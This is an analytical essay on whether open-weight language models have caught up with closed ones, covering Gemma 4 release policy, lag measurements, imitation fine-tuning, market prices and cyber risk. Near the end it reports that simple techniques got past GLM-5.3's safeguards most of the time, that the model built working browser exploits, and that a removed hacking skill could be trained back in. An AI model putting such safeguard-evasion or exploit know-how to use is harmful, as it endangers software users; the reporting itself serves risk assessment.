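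On these two tests, the one-year rule only just held for Gemma 4. Gemma does better on Arena, where in June 2026 Gemma 4 31B scored 1451, against 1508 for the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. On Arena's scale, a 57-point gap means that people would prefer the weaker model's answer about 42% of the time. But people's preferences are a poor guide to how well a model can hack or help with a weapon, so the two harder tests are probably more useful here.

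The missing test results matter more because Gemma 4 matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the closed model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, an early warning that future models might reach the level Google considers critical. The model also showed accurate and detailed technical abilities that might lower some barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm for people with few resources. It did not reach the critical level in either area. Equal science scores don't prove that Gemma 4 can hack as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outsiders could have checked if Google had published the hacking results.

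A fixed delay also becomes riskier as the frontier advances, because it gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities but doesn't make the delayed model harmless. In June 2026 the US government thought Anthropic's strongest models dangerous enough to freeze. Under a strict one-year rule, Google could publish the weights of an equally capable model in mid-2027, before Hassabis's 18 months were up. He presumably wouldn't want that, so the rule also needs a limit on how capable a released model can be.

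### Safety, business and the memo's advice

Gemma, which Google first released nine months after the memo leaked, is very close to the small open-weight models Sernau had recommended. This doesn't show that the memo led Google to release it, since Google had been giving away language models for years, including BERT in 2018, and Hassabis had rejected the memo's conclusions.

Keeping the large models closed also fits both reasons Hassabis gave The Verge, because those models can do more harm and are the ones Google sells. Small models attract developers without taking many customers from Gemini. The policy as a whole therefore can't show which reason mattered more. Only cases where the two reasons would lead to different decisions can help much with that.

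The move to Apache 2.0 looks mainly commercial. Google dropped its legal restrictions on use in April 2026, three months before Hassabis warned about dangerous open models, and businesses benefited most. El Abd and colleagues begin even their safety chapter by describing open models as "central to enterprise infrastructure". But dropping the restrictions is weak evidence that Google was indifferent to safety, because they had done so little to stop criminals.

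Google's cap on size is more ambiguous, since it could reflect either caution or a wish to protect Gemini's sales. By June 2026, Chinese developers' open models with more than 700 billion weights ranked above Gemma 4 31B on Arena. Google didn't release a larger model, though it would have had reason to if it had wanted only to win over developers. Small size is also becoming a weaker guarantee of safety as small models improve. El Abd and colleagues found that a Gemma 4 model with 2.3 billion effective weights roughly matched the 27B Gemma 3 of a year earlier.

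The old Gemini models are better evidence of a commercial motive. By early 2025, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was more than a year old and stronger open models were available, so Google could have published its weights under both the one-year rule and the "negligible effect" argument, but it kept them closed. Google may have feared that attackers would study the weights for weaknesses shared with newer Gemini models, but competitors could also have learned from them how Google builds its flagship products.

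## Whether open-weight models removed the advantage of closed labs

Google can keep the weights of its best models private and still lose its advantage if other developers' open-weight models become just as good. Sernau expected this to happen quickly. By December 2026, open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. But the strongest open models came from companies that could pay for large training runs, and customers still spent most of their money on closed models.

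### How far behind open-weight models are

Sernau thought open models were already close to the frontier in April 2023. SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, later called Llama 2 70B the first open model to approach the frontier, but Meta didn't release that model until July.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on which test is used and which release dates are compared. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as an open model to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

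Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 by then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

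The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. By Raschka's figures, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, put the average at about three months in October 2025 and found an average of four months for early 2026. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same, because three months cover more progress when the frontier moves faster.

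The estimates differ partly over which dates to use. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and counting to that day would cut Raschka's 64 days to 52. Closed labs may also have had equally good models for some time before releasing them, which would make the true lag longer.

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or because its questions end up in their training data. The trend also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the widest gap, 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around DeepSeek-R1, a month later.

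Open-weight models are also further behind at some tasks than others. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in hacking and related skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model in that estimate was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A developer can also widen this gap on purpose. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

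On one measure, Sernau's prediction that open models would overtake OpenAI's came true three and a half years later. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. The lead over GPT-6 Astra was small, and by December a closed model was again well ahead on Raschka's index.

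### Small models and cheap updates

Three weeks after the memo came out, most of the team behind Koala published a much less hopeful study of the method they had used to build it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. They varied the training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

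Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference. Adding more ChatGPT data helped little, while starting from a larger model helped a lot. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

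This finding undercut much of the memo's evidence, since Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were all trained on output from OpenAI's models. But it covers only small models and the methods of 2023, so it doesn't show that imitation must fail at every scale.

The open-weight developers that caught up built better base models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's size as 3 trillion weights, 150 times the 20 billion that Sernau wanted Google to take seriously. The model overtook rivals including models from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, and none of these came from volunteers stacking LoRA updates on one another.

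Epoch AI estimated that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly ten times as many as the largest LLaMA. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is eleven times the K2.5 figure. Yet K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, and GPT-5, then less than six months old, scored 150. Training a model that comes close to the best seems to cost far less than training the best one, though still far more than a volunteer could pay.

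Sernau was partly right about reusing old weights. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, and the main difference is much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Moonshot cut its lag from 95 days to 64 without training a new model from scratch. This is close to what Sernau recommended, except that one company did the work with its own computing power.

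He was also right that small models would become much more useful. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models that were at most a year old. This fits Gemma 4's lag of about a year. But developers like Google mostly made this progress by training new small models, not by collecting other people's updates.

The memo underrated computing power, which labs need for training, experiments and serving customers. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. This gap may matter more as training methods change. Developers could once copy much of a closed model's ability by training on its complete answers. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argued that this works less well for coding agents, because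 the simulated tasks on which a lab trains its agents now matter most and are much easier to hide.

### What customers pay for

The third prediction was that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Nagle and Yue (2025) tested this almost directly in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They treated the memo as the best-known example of the view that price and performance largely decide which model people choose.

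The data came from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on graduate-level science questions and cost about a sixth as much. But they accounted for only about 20% of the tokens processed and 4% of the revenue. In one week in September, revenue was $4.2 million from closed models and $142,000 from open ones.

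Open models' low prices came from competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Even so, some customers chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that moving these customers to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved about $25 billion across the whole market in 2025.

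Not all of that $25 billion was waste, because a benchmark doesn't measure everything a customer needs. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle said companies build whole systems around a closed model, and moving them is costly. Some also worry about reliability, regulation or security. He thought other fears were mistaken, such as the belief that using an open model makes private data public.

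Use has since shifted toward open-weight models much more than spending has. Vercel, which runs a similar service, reported that open-weight models processed 56% of its tokens in August 2026 but accounted for 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). Those shares imply that customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models. By October, the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026). On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled more than half of all tokens in one week of November, with two DeepSeek models in first and second place (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

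EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token also fell 83% between early January and mid-November, while total spending rose 7.6-fold. Some of the drop must come from cheaper computing and from customers switching to cheaper models. But as Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI*, open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market. Sernau was wrong that people would stop paying, but free models seem to limit how much closed labs can charge for work that an open model can also do.

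Customers still pay a premium for work that only the newest models can do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more and more repetitive tasks. On harder work, a three-month lead can be worth a lot of money to a customer who can't wait.

OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who want to switch easily, and their figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, direct contracts and models that people run on their own machines. The closed labs' apps are much bigger businesses than either platform. In October 2025, just after Nagle and Yue's data ended, OpenAI said more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Alphabet said the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025.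 Anthropic's had passed $5 billion by August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of that year. Patience reported in October 2026 that it was still growing fast, but more slowly than before.

Many people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never compare models. Google can offer them Gemini through its search engine, Android phones and office software. Sernau cited Chrome and Android as examples of how to win over outside developers, but they proved just as useful for reaching ordinary users. Google can also fund AI with its advertising profits, so it doesn't need each model to earn back its cost right away.

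A company can therefore keep its customers after losing its lead in capability, or have a very good model and only a weak hold on its users. Google's share of combined spending on Google and Anthropic models on OpenRouter rose by more than ten percentage points in a single week after it launched Gemini 4 Neon, reaching 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). Developers who can switch models by changing a line of code give a company little protection from competitors. Sernau wrote mostly about capability and gave little thought to habit or the difficulty of switching.

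Meta, the memo's "one clear winner", has moved partly towards closed models. In October 2026 it released its strongest model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model, and three days later it published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience noted that Meta makes no money directly from either.

### Whether Google could keep its secrets

Google DeepMind tried to keep more of its research to itself. Seven current and former researchers told the Financial Times that the laboratory had made it harder to publish (*DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, April 2025). Generative AI papers it considered strategic had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all large language models.

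All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, which supports Sernau's point about staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had to wait up to a year after leaving before they could join a competitor. Google evidently thought its employees' knowledge was worth protecting. That makes Sernau's worry look reasonable, but it doesn't show that secrecy is useless.

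The six-month wait for Google's delayed papers is longer than the typical lag of the best open-weight models, so these models' developers can't be depending mainly on those papers. They may be learning from former staff, from closed models' outputs or from each other's publications, or making the same discoveries independently. Sernau was largely right that withholding papers would not keep competitors far behind. But competitors can't get Google's chips or users by hiring its staff.

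### What a short lag changes

A closed lab with a three-month lead has about three months to sell each new level of ability before an open-weight model offers it too. A rule that delayed open-weight releases by three months would double that time. Closed labs therefore have a stronger commercial reason to want such a rule than they had in 2023, when open models were weaker. But their revenue makes it hard to argue that they need protection to survive, as some readers of the memo supposed OpenAI did.

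The same short lag limits what one company can prevent by restricting access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Those organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

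Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's results also support the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that it was no longer possible to reserve such abilities for well-meaning users. That is probably right over a year or more, but the debate still matters for the months before then, when defenders could find flaws that attackers with weaker models might miss. Restricting access may also lengthen that period a little, since competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

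In 2024, Hassabis suggested holding back weights for a year. This delay prevents much less harm when other developers release the weights of similarly capable models after three to seven months. It then mostly ensures that Google's own releases add little to the danger.

A short lag also means any danger from open weights arrives sooner. If a closed model became able to give serious help with a biological weapon, and open-weight models followed at their recent pace, governments might have only a few months to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the safety group SaferAI had found that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky requests in the evaluation. Open-weight developers can do more than rely on refusals. Moonshot,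 for example, chose to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, although someone with the weights and enough computing power could try to train it back in.
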